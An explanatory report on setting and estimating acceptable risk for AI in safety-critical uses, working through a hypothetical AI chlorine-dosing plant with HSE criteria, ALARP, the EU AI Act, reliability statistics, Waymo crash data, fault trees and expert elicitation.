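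To apply it to five deaths, somebody has to choose how steep the line is. The simplest choice is to keep frequency multiplied by deaths constant, so that an accident with a tenth of the deaths may happen ten times as often:

F × N = 1/5,000 × 50 = 1/100

For N = 5, F is 1/500. The water plant may have one fatal overdose in 500 years.

HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, assumed a line of this slope and placed the broadly acceptable boundary a hundred times lower, which for five deaths would be one accident in 50,000 years. HSE has since withdrawn that guidance, and other slopes are possible. A regulator who thought large accidents were especially bad might draw a line twice as steep on the graph's logarithmic scales. If that line passed through the same HSE point, it would allow a five-death accident once in 50 years. The choice of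 point also matters. The Netherlands long used a guide value of once in 100,000 years for accidents that kill ten or more people, whereas the scaled HSE line allows them once in 1,000 years.

The table applies each limit to the hypothetical plant, assuming that it runs all year and that everyone is equally exposed.

| Criterion | Limit | Fatal overdoses allowed at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| HSE's individual limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 per person per year | 10 a year |
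| Minimum endogenous mortality | 1 in 100,000 per person per year | 1 a year |
| HSE's broadly acceptable individual risk | 1 in a million per person per year | 1 in 10 years |
| HSE's limit for accidents with many deaths, scaled to five | 50 or more deaths no oftener than once in 5,000 years | 1 in 500 years |
| Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure | 1 in a billion per hour | About 1 in 114,000 years |

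The strictest limit is more than a million times as strict as the loosest, so the choice of criterion could easily matter more than the quality of the risk assessment. Almost any estimate would meet at least one criterion, which is another reason to choose the criterion before estimating the risk.

One accident in 500 years is a reasonable outer limit for the plant, because it is the only figure in the table that regulators designed for accidents in which one site kills several members of the public. However, HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam. Poisoned tap water may also be too different. The limit also covers all the hazards at a site combined. The hypothetical utility can use the whole limit for chlorine overdoses only because the example includes no other way for the plant to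 kill five people. A real utility would have to divide it between overdoses and other hazards, such as a leak from the chlorine store.

The third weakness, which is more particular to AI, is that HSE's limit applies to one site, while a developer can sell the same dosing system to a thousand plants. If each plant has a fatal overdose once in 500 years, together they will average two a year. One bad update could also affect many plants in the same week. Each utility could meet its own limit while the country faced a total risk that nobody had agreed to accept.

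### Reducing the risk below the limit

A utility that meets the limit still has an ALARP duty if its risk is in the tolerable zone. Even in the broadly acceptable zone, HSE expects organisations to take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable. The 1 in 500 figure only marks the point where the risk becomes too high to consider accepting. HSE (2025) took the same approach in a policy statement on asbestos. It concluded that lowering the legal exposure limit would do little for health by itself, and industry experts told it that the duty to reduce exposure below the limit remained effective.

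The test for "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must therefore still take a precaution when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk.

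Written as a formula, the owner may refuse a precaution only if:

cost > disproportion factor × value of the harm prevented

The courts have never said how large the factor is. In its advice on cost-benefit analysis, HSE says it has no algorithm for finding it and judges each case separately. Its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb that HSE gave to a public inquiry in 1987: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

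The choice of factor can decide whether a safety measure is required. In this example, the water plant is at its limit of one fatal overdose in 500 years, which averages 0.01 deaths a year. An extra shut-off valve would prevent nine in ten overdoses, or 0.009 deaths a year. The withdrawn HSE guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices, which makes the valve worth £14,850 a year, or £297,000 over a life of 20 years. (Discounting future benefits would lower this a little.) With a factor of 2, the utility must buy the valve if it costs up to £594,000. With a factor of 10, the threshold rises to £2.97 million, so a £1 million valve would be compulsory only under the higher factor.

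A factor nearer to 10 seems better here than 2, though the choice isn't obvious. The plant is at the very edge of what is tolerable for an accident with several deaths, and HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes advice that the judgement should always reflect the possibility of many people dying at once. The argument for 2 is that, at one overdose in 500 years, the average customer's yearly risk is only 1 in 50 million. But that figure is low mainly because the plant has so many customers.

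The calculation also leaves out money that the valve would save the utility, such as the cost of flushing the network and supplying bottled water. HSE says that such savings should count against the cost of the precaution. It also says that nobody may use a cost-benefit analysis as the sole argument for leaving out a precaution, or to undermine established good practice. In most industries, decisions about precautions rest almost entirely on good practice. An inspector checks whether the site has the protections that similar sites have, and cost-benefit analysis matters only for precautions beyond those.

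ALARP is weakest for AI here because plants have long experience of chlorine pumps and alarms, but there is little settled practice for an AI system that controls them. The utility therefore has to rely more on the calculation, which depends on the estimated frequency of overdoses. If the true figure is one in 50 years rather than one in 500, the valve is worth ten times as much. HSE advises varying the doubtful figures to see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the utility can't honestly claim that the valve is unreasonable.

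HSE said in 2025 that it was reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors but didn't intend to change the principles of its framework. According to the minutes of a board meeting (HSE, 2026), employers' existing duty to manage workplace risks includes those from their use of AI. British employers therefore already have an ALARP duty for AI in the workplace.

### At least as safe as what it replaces

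Another way to set a limit is to require a new system to be at least as safe as the old one. French railways call this principle *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Similarly, under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

Comparing an AI system's risk with that of the system it would replace avoids having to decide what risk people ought to accept, since they already live with the existing one. It also stops a utility from rejecting the AI system for mistakes that human operators make more often. But the utility has to know how safe the old system was, and for rare accidents it usually doesn't. Forty years of manual dosing without a fatal overdose would be unsurprising whether the true rate were one in 100 years or one in 10,000.

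The word "overall" is also a problem, because the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. Suppose that the AI halves the number of days with too little chlorine, preventing some stomach illness, but makes a fatal overdose slightly more likely. It might still be safer in total. The British wording specifies careful and competent drivers because average drivers include drunk ones, which would make the comparison easier to pass. A comparison with a badly run water plant would be just as easy. It makes sense to use this test alongside a fixed limit, so that nobody can justify a dangerous new system by pointing to a bad existing one.

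### AI rules that leave the number open

General rules for AI require somebody to set a limit on risk but don't specify what it should be. Under Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act, the residual risk from each hazard of a high-risk AI system, and the system's overall residual risk, must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article gives no numerical limit. The developer must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", then add controls for those it can't eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

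These high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, they now start on 2 December 2027. Those uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A dosing system whose malfunction could poison people would probably count as such a component. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

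European standards bodies are writing a standard, prEN 18228, to explain how developers can comply. The May 2026 draft in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* requires developers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, both for each residual risk and for the total, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". The draft was out for comment and may change. The standard is due to be published on 30 March 2027, about eight months before the first duties apply.

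If the EU formally adopts the finished standard, a developer that follows it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act. The developer would choose the limit, estimate the risk and compare the two, while having a financial interest in selling the product. The draft includes some protections against abuse, including a process for setting and updating the criteria, responsibilities for management and an annex on the evidence behind the criteria. But two developers of dosing systems could still follow it properly and set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand.

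The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helps organisations rank their risks but doesn't prescribe how much risk they should tolerate. NIST's reason is that tolerance depends on the setting, the use, and the laws and norms that apply. NIST does say that development and deployment should cease safely if severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present. It also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be usable where nobody has worked out how to specify a tolerance for AI risk.

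There is good reason for this reticence, since no single figure could suit a chlorine pump, a system for sorting job applications and a chatbot. The thresholds that AI companies set for releasing their own models don't provide the figure either, because they concern what a model can do rather than how often it may cause harm in a particular plant. The water utility therefore has to get the number from its own sector or choose one itself. It should also ask which criterion the developer used, and whether it applied per hour, per plant or to all customers together.

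### "As far as possible" or as far as is reasonable

A law could avoid setting a numerical limit on risk by requiring developers to reduce risk as far as possible. The European Commission proposed this in its 2021 draft of the AI Act. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, argued that the rule was unworkable because a developer can always add one more precaution and would never know when to stop.

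They based this on experience with medical devices, where EU law uses the same phrase, "as far as possible". In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated the phrase as similar to ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Under a revised European version, manufacturers had to reduce all risks without considering cost. Device certifiers reported that they no longer knew where risk reduction should end. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep weighing costs but to put the analysis in a separate document. Certifiers accepted "state of the art" precautions as proof that a manufacturer had done everything possible, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought that this often meant little more than current good practice in the industry. The strict rule had therefore left industry custom to determine how far to reduce risk and encouraged companies to hide their reasoning.

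Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a test of reasonableness, which courts already use in negligence cases. Courts weigh how likely and how severe the harm is against what a precaution would cost and how much it would reduce the usefulness of the activity. For example, a speed limit of 5 km/h would prevent most road deaths, but hardly anyone wants one because it would make driving much less useful. They suggested ALARP as a compromise, because its requirement of gross disproportion favours safety and risk managers already understand it.

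The objection to Fraser and Bello y Villarino's position is that "reasonable" gives a company room to favour itself. Even judges find it hard to weigh lives against costs, and an engineer whose company profits from lower costs is in a worse position to do it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino accept that this objection is strong, and that "as far as possible" has some value as a signal that regulators won't tolerate recklessness. They answer that companies weigh costs under either rule, and that outsiders can challenge the weighing only if companies do it openly. They also want regulators to issue guidance and affected people to have a say. Without those safeguards the objection would largely stand, because an open calculation is of little use if nobody outside the company examines it.

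The Act as passed falls between the two positions. It replaced "as far as possible" with the European Parliament's wording, "as far as technically feasible", but left out the Parliament's requirement that the risk be "reasonably" judged acceptable. Article 9 also limits the duty to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce, and refers to an appropriate balance in carrying out the measures. A developer could cite those passages to argue that cost matters, but this will remain uncertain until regulators or courts interpret them.

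### Limits on harm to people's rights

The AI Act treats risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, the same way as risks to health and safety. The draft in iTeh Standards therefore counts interference with a right as a harm, even if the person suffers no loss and never finds out. None of the limits for fatal accidents can simply be applied to such harms.

Setting a limit is difficult partly because some harms are hard to measure. Deaths are easy to count and can be compared between plants, but there is no agreed scale for comparing a privacy intrusion with an unfair refusal of credit, or either of them with a death.

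The larger difficulty is that frequency is often the wrong thing to measure. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan to 1 in 10,000 applicants because of their ethnic origin. HSE tolerates a risk of death at that rate, but each refusal is unlawful discrimination, and its rarity is no defence. Now suppose a water utility uses an AI system to read every household's hourly consumption to find leaks. This interferes with the privacy of all its customers, yet it may be lawful if it has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. Legality depends mainly on whether the interference is justified.

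The draft standard separates "qualified" rights, where the law permits interference under certain conditions, from "absolute" rights, which nobody may limit even in an emergency. The prohibition of torture is the usual example of an absolute right. No rate of violations is acceptable for such a right, but no developer can prove that the chance of a violation is zero. An annex covers how to set criteria for interfering with rights and how protection varies.

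Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubted that standards bodies should set these limits. Members of these bodies come mostly from the technology industry and have little experience of human rights, and civil society groups often lack the money or standing to take part. A utility or bank can at least avoid making the problem worse by keeping rights out of its numerical risk score. If a utility gives discrimination 2 points out of 5 and adds that to the score for equipment failure, a more reliable pump could appear to make up for treating some customers unlawfully.

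## Estimating the chance of harm

The hypothetical water plant can consider its AI dosing system only if fatal overdoses would happen less than once in 500 years on average, so the utility has to estimate how often they would happen. If similar systems have run for long enough, it can use their record. If not, it has to combine estimates of separate events, such as how often a probe fails and how often the AI would act on the false reading.

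### What a clean record can show

Suppose the dosing system has run for T years without a fatal overdose. The true rate may still be above zero, because a system that rarely fails will usually have a clean record too. But the record does make high rates unlikely. If overdoses happen at random, at an average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

P(no overdoses) = e^(−λT)

Statisticians then ask how high λ could be before such a clean record became surprising. By convention, they count an outcome as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening:

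e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λT = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/T

By the rule of three, a system that has no failures in a period T has a failure rate below about 3/T, with 95% confidence. This means that if the rate were 3/T or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that period would be at most one in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance the system is safe, which would also depend on what else people know about it.

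Forty years without an overdose at one plant therefore show only that the rate is below 3/40 per year, or about one overdose in 13 years. To show that it is below one in 500 years, the utility needs 3 × 500 = 1,500 plant-years without an overdose, which a hundred identical plants could accumulate in 15 years.

A system ten times as safe as the limit requires, averaging one fatal overdose per 5,000 plant-years, could still fail this test, because it has a 26% chance of at least one during 1,500 plant-years. A single overdose changes the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the plants would then need about 2,370 plant-years in total, with no second overdose, to pass.

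Testing quickly becomes impossible as the limit on failures gets stricter. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considered software that must fail less than about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion failure-free hours, or more than 340,000 years on one computer. The paper also examined a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the system chooses among their outputs by vote. If the versions fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure rates to get a very low combined rate. But versions can share mistakes, and Butler and Finelli argued that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

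Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if people know only that a system has run for some period without failing, they can give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. Combining this with other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice and models of how a system's parts combine, justified claims of higher reliability, but not nearly high enough to meet the most demanding targets.

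The water plant's limit is more than 200 times looser than one failure in a billion hours. It is still out of reach for a single utility, but perhaps not for a developer with hundreds of customers.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least that safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating their fatality rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

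### The robotaxi record

One company has now nearly driven the 275 million miles. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. The miles come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo published these comparisons with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas:

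| Type of crash | Waymo compared with human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% fewer | 841 crashes |
| Airbag deployment | 82% fewer | 357 crashes |
| Serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 55 crashes |
| Death alone | No separate result | Too few miles |

The figures count crashes regardless of who caused them, and the human crash rate used for comparison is a statistical estimate. According to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, Waymo took police data from the areas where its cars operate, adjusted them for location and type of road, and left out freeways. It also added injury crashes that people probably hadn't reported to the police, a correction Clubic puts at 32%. This raises the estimated human crash rate, but without it Waymo would still have had roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

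The result for serious crashes is based on very few events. A 95% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes implies that Waymo had about 3 and human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo could easily have had 1 or 8 by chance. Even so, if the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction is probably at least 85%. The number of miles is large enough, so the main doubt is about the comparison with human drivers.

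Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* found one death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road, and was hit by another car, which drove off. Few people would blame the Waymo car, but the death still counts here because the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death in the record, their test would require about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Their benchmark also covers rural roads and freeways, so it isn't a good match for taxis on city streets.

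Waymo did the analysis itself. The main independent check is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers. It covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure, but in Austin Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. The study supports Waymo's claims but does not verify them, because it covers less than a fifth of the miles in Waymo's analysis and none after 2024.

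Critics have questioned how far the figures apply. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports several objections:

- Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that dashboards of combined figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases and minor incidents.
- Other critics say that Waymo is comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. Part of the benefit may therefore come from automatic emergency braking, which a human driver could have too.
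- David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, says that the current system of data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

Waymo acknowledges that it rarely snows where its cars operate and that the comparison can't account for every difference, such as the time of day. The objection about emergency braking matters for judging whether the software drives better than a person, but it matters less to a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, because the realistic alternative is the cars and drivers already on its streets.

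There is strong evidence that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than human drivers do on the kinds of street where the taxis now drive. They probably kill fewer people too, but this has not yet been shown. A water utility can't expect evidence that good, because fatal overdoses are much rarer than crashes with injuries. Human drivers would have had about a thousand such crashes over the distance Waymo has driven, whereas a plant at its limit would have one fatal overdose in 500 years.

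The utility could instead count milder events, such as doses outside the normal range, and use them to estimate how often serious ones occur. But in the IIHS study, all crashes and injury crashes fell by different amounts, so an improvement at one level of severity doesn't imply the same improvement at another.

### Adding what people already know

The rule of three leaves out everything engineers knew about a system before it started running. That seems wasteful if they have, say, a mathematical proof about part of its software or long experience with a very similar controller.

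Bayesian inference uses such knowledge. The assessor begins with a "prior", which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates these probabilities as the system runs. But hardly anyone can honestly give a probability for every possible failure rate, so the answer may depend on details that the assessor made up.

Conservative Bayesian inference is a way round this. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, assessors state only what they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below a certain value. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

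Suppose the water plant's engineers are 80% confident, before the AI system starts, that it would cause a fatal overdose less than once in 5,000 years. They want to be 95% confident that it meets the limit of one in 500. The most pessimistic prior puts the 80% at exactly one in 5,000, the worst rate that fits their belief. It puts the other 20% just above one in 500, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After T years without a fatal overdose, their confidence that the system meets the limit is:

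0.8e^(−T/5000) ÷ (0.8e^(−T/5000) + 0.2e^(−T/500))

This reaches 95% after about 870 plant-years. The table shows how much the answer depends on where the engineers start.

| Initial confidence that the rate is below one in 5,000 years | Failure-free plant-years needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1,640 |
| 80% | About 870 |
| 90% | About 415 |
| 95% | None |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes from similar calculations for self-driving cars that the method could cut testing to a feasible amount if people already have fairly high confidence in a car. This is true, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. At the water plant, forty perfect years would raise the engineers' confidence only from 80% to 81%. Anyone reviewing their estimate should therefore spend most of the time checking where the 80% came from, because the calculation can't make up for an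 unreliable source, such as the developer's sales team.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) also describes a surprising result of this method. If test runs may be related and the evidence beforehand is weak, more successful runs can reduce the confidence that a cautious assessor should have. A long series of successes may mean that the system is reliable, but it may also mean that the runs were so alike that one success made the next almost certain. In that case, a thousand successes provide little more evidence than the first. For example, if a river stays clear all summer, the dosing system operates under nearly the same conditions for ninety days.

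### What the record assumes

All these methods assume that the future will resemble the past. For an AI system, that depends first on whether the software stays the same. *Safety Case Templates* states the strict rule that testing supports a claim about reliability only if the tests used the same version of the software.

AI systems often break this rule. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, who work on safety at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (2025) that traditional control software keeps the performance it had when engineers approved it. If an AI system goes on learning after approval, its performance may get better or worse.

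The developer's updates cause the same problem. Suppose a thousand plants use the dosing system and the developer updates it every three months. Each version then runs for 250 plant-years before the next replaces it. If there are no fatal overdoses in that time, the rule of three shows only that the version causes fewer than one per 83 plant-years. The developer would need 6,000 plants to reach 1,500 plant-years between updates. Waymo's total goes back to 2019, so it also combines many versions. It is better evidence that Waymo tends to produce safe software than that its latest version is safe.

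Discarding the whole record after every small change would be excessive, since correcting the spelling on a screen shouldn't affect the dose. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that carry some confidence over from the old version to the new one. These extensions require an assumption about the update, for example that it improved the system. An engineer can defend that assumption for a short control program by comparing the two versions line by line, but nobody can check a large retrained neural network that way. After retraining such a network, the utility should treat the old record as background evidence about the developer and start counting again.

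The conditions also have to be representative. A thousand plants on calm rivers provide little evidence about a plant on a river that floods, however many years of operation they add up to. A thousand plants running the same software also aren't a thousand separate tests of it. If they share a fault that appears only during a drought, they may all look safe until then.

Finally, some failures may go unnoticed. Five deaths from chlorine would be hard to miss, but smaller overdoses might be mistaken for stomach illness, and the plant's log may not record why a dose was wrong. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by braking when it shouldn't or by not braking when it should. They show that if the data record that the monitor failed but not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even while trying to interpret the data cautiously.

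Salako and Muhammad also discuss the effect of interventions. If a car brakes and doesn't crash, nobody knows whether it would have crashed without braking. Analysts can use the logs to simulate this, but the result depends on their simulator. The same problem arises whenever an operator at the water plant overrides the AI.

### Building an estimate from parts

If no useful record exists, engineers can divide the accident into steps and estimate the chance of each one. The US nuclear industry developed the standard method for this. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident in a complex system.

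An event tree starts with something going wrong and maps what could happen next. It branches at each safeguard, which either works or fails. The table shows the worst branch for the water plant, using invented figures.

| Step | How often it happens | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads falsely low | Twice a year | 2 a year |
| The AI responds with a dangerous dose | 1 time in 20 | 0.1 a year |
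| The high-chlorine alarm fails | 1 time in 50 | 0.002 a year |
| The operator doesn't notice in time | 1 time in 10 | 0.0002 a year |

The result is one fatal overdose in 5,000 years, which is ten times better than the limit.

A fault tree works in the other direction. It starts with a failure and asks what could have caused it. Suppose the alarm fails if its sensor is dead or if somebody has switched it off, and each has a 1 in 100 chance. Either is enough, so engineers call this an OR gate. The combined chance is:

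0.01 + 0.01 − (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0199

That is about 1 in 50, the figure in the event tree. The subtraction avoids double-counting cases in which both things have happened. If the alarm failed only when both had happened, this would be an AND gate, and the engineers would multiply the two chances instead.

This approach can greatly reduce the amount of testing. The utility can feed the AI a false probe reading in a simulator as often as it likes, instead of waiting 1,500 years to see an overdose. By the rule of three, 60 varied trials without a dangerous dose would support the figure of 1 in 20. Plants often have records for the other steps, which involve alarms, probes and people.

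Multiplying the figures is valid only if each one accounts for the failures before it. Suppose the alarm takes its reading from the same faulty probe as the AI. It will fail every time the probe reads low, instead of 1 time in 50. One overdose in 5,000 years becomes one in 100 years, five times the limit, even though none of the equipment has become less reliable. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event makes both the AI and its safeguard fail. It is easy to overlook because every figure in the table can be correct on its own.

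The table also covers only one way for an accident to begin. A bad update and a flood that brings water unlike anything in the AI's training data would each need their own tree. Jackson and colleagues think the classical method fits AI poorly mainly because it assumes that engineers can identify in advance most of the ways a system could fail. That assumption works for pumps and valves. But a large language model (an AI trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind chatbots) works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is hard to follow, and its errors may not look like errors. The small dosing controller is closer to a pump in this respect, so trees suit it better than they suit a general-purpose AI agent with access to the plant's computers.

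Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapted the method for general-purpose AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Their assessors go systematically through aspects of the AI rather than starting with accidents that people already worry about. These aspects include its capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. The assessors consider harm from competence as well as incompetence, since skill at finding faults in control software, for example, could make an AI dangerous. They then trace how each aspect could lead to harm, working both forwards from the aspect and backwards from the harm.

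For likelihood, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, report that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest this formula:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

The assessors place the chance of harm in a broad band, often spanning a factor of ten or more, and combine it with a band for severity to get one of ten risk levels. When evidence is thin, a band reflects the uncertainty better than an exact figure, but it can be too broad to settle a decision. If the assessors estimated that the water plant would have one overdose every 100 to 1,000 years, they couldn't tell whether it met its limit of one every 500 years.

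Jackson and colleagues call the adapted method "robust and defensible", but Wisakanto is one of them, so their judgment isn't independent. Murray and colleagues think the method's thoroughness could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

### Asking experts for the numbers

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the French AI safety organisation SaferAI, went further and tried to put figures on every step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies their method to criminals and states that use AI for cyberattacks. Its nine models cover attacks from amateur phishing to state espionage, and two of them concern attacks meant to disrupt infrastructure.

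They started by choosing scenarios, since combining every type of attacker, target and method would have given hundreds. Each scenario has four main factors:

yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated these factors for a world without AI, using past incidents and threat reports. With this baseline, they could judge how much AI adds, which is easier than judging the total. They also split the chance of success into the steps of an attack, such as breaking into a network and then moving through it.

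Next, they estimated how AI changes each factor. No records showed this directly, so they measured AI ability with two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They asked experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a given step if an AI could do tasks up to a given level of difficulty.

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US nuclear regulator also uses this kind of structured questioning, called expert elicitation. The process is slow. One risk model needed about 50 sets of answers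 from each expert, so the nine experts worked only on the model of ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight risk models, Murray and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts, and one real expert checked for implausible answers.

Monte Carlo simulation combines the experts' answers. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damage that reflects both how unsure each expert was and how much the experts disagreed.

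In the models' estimates, the AI available in October 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and slightly lowered it in the other two, large-company ransomware and state espionage. Murray and colleagues think the decreases are partly an artefact, because the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline, which lowered the average.

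The human experts disagreed widely, especially about quantities such as the number of attackers. One gave a figure one third of the no-AI baseline and had apparently ignored it. Another gave the same answers for easy and hard tasks. The combined estimates were so skewed that a few very high values largely determined the average, which lay above the middle half of the results.

For the one model that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities differed from the humans' by only 6% on average. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%. When the estimates were multiplied together, the increase in risk could be more than ten times higher using the humans' estimates than using the simulated experts', and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

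Multiplying estimates compounds such differences. In a hypothetical case, 100 criminal groups each make ten attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000, so the yearly damage is $10 million. An expert who overestimates each of these four factors by 50% would put the damage at about $51 million.

The models also don't show how defenders might respond and can't cover kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues warn that they probably underestimate rare but enormous losses. In a small but more encouraging test, the team secretly altered three of twelve baseline probabilities before giving them to an expert reviewer, who objected to all three. This suggests that a good reviewer can catch a bad figure, although the test involved only one reviewer and the baseline figures are the ones backed by the most data.

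### Whether the numbers are worth having

Critics could object that an estimate such as $51 million is falsely precise. Knight's warning that a guess can look like a real probability applies here, especially if a summary for the board repeats the figure from the engineers' report without its error range.

The modellers accept much of this. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), members of the same team write that they don't claim numerical methods are more accurate than verbal ones, and that the results are only as valid as their assumptions. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions at this stage. They publish the figures because numbers let experts see exactly where they disagree. Numerical predictions are also easier to test. If damage doesn't rise tenfold as a model predicted, something in the model needs fixing, but a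 prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is almost impossible to disprove.

This is a good defence of making the estimates and using them to compare options. In the water plant's event tree, an alarm with its own probe reduces the risk far more than a slightly better operator does, even if several of the figures are wrong by a factor of two. The defence is weaker when the estimates are used to decide whether to accept the risk, because that decision depends on the actual level. Suppose the engineers think the AI would respond to a false reading with a dangerous dose somewhere between 1 time in 200 and every time. With the other figures unchanged, the estimate then runs from one fatal overdose in 50,000 years to one in 250. The best guess is well within the limit of one in 500, but the high end of the range exceeds it, so the utility can't say that the system meets its criterion.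 It can narrow the range by testing the AI's response in a simulator, if the simulator is realistic enough for the results to hold at the plant.

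## Deciding when the odds cannot be calculated

Sometimes only one end of the estimated range meets the acceptance criterion, or the engineers have no estimate they can defend. The organisation still has to decide, because carrying on as before is itself a choice and may also lead to deaths.

A second hypothetical case, with invented figures, shows the problem better than the water plant, where the AI mainly steadies chlorine levels and lowers the chemical bill. A group of ten hospitals is considering an AI system that sets doses of a blood thinner. Too little of the drug lets clots form, and too much causes bleeding. If the system is sound, it will save three lives a year for ten years. If it is unsound, a hidden fault will kill 20 patients before the hospitals find it and withdraw the system.

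### The value of waiting

The expected value of a choice is its average result, weighted by probability. To calculate it, the hospitals multiply each possible result by its probability and add up the answers. If p is the chance that the system is unsound, the expected number of lives saved by deploying it now is:

30(1 − p) − 20p = 30 − 50p

This is positive whenever p is below 60%, so a manager who considered nothing else might deploy a system that is more likely to be unsound than sound.

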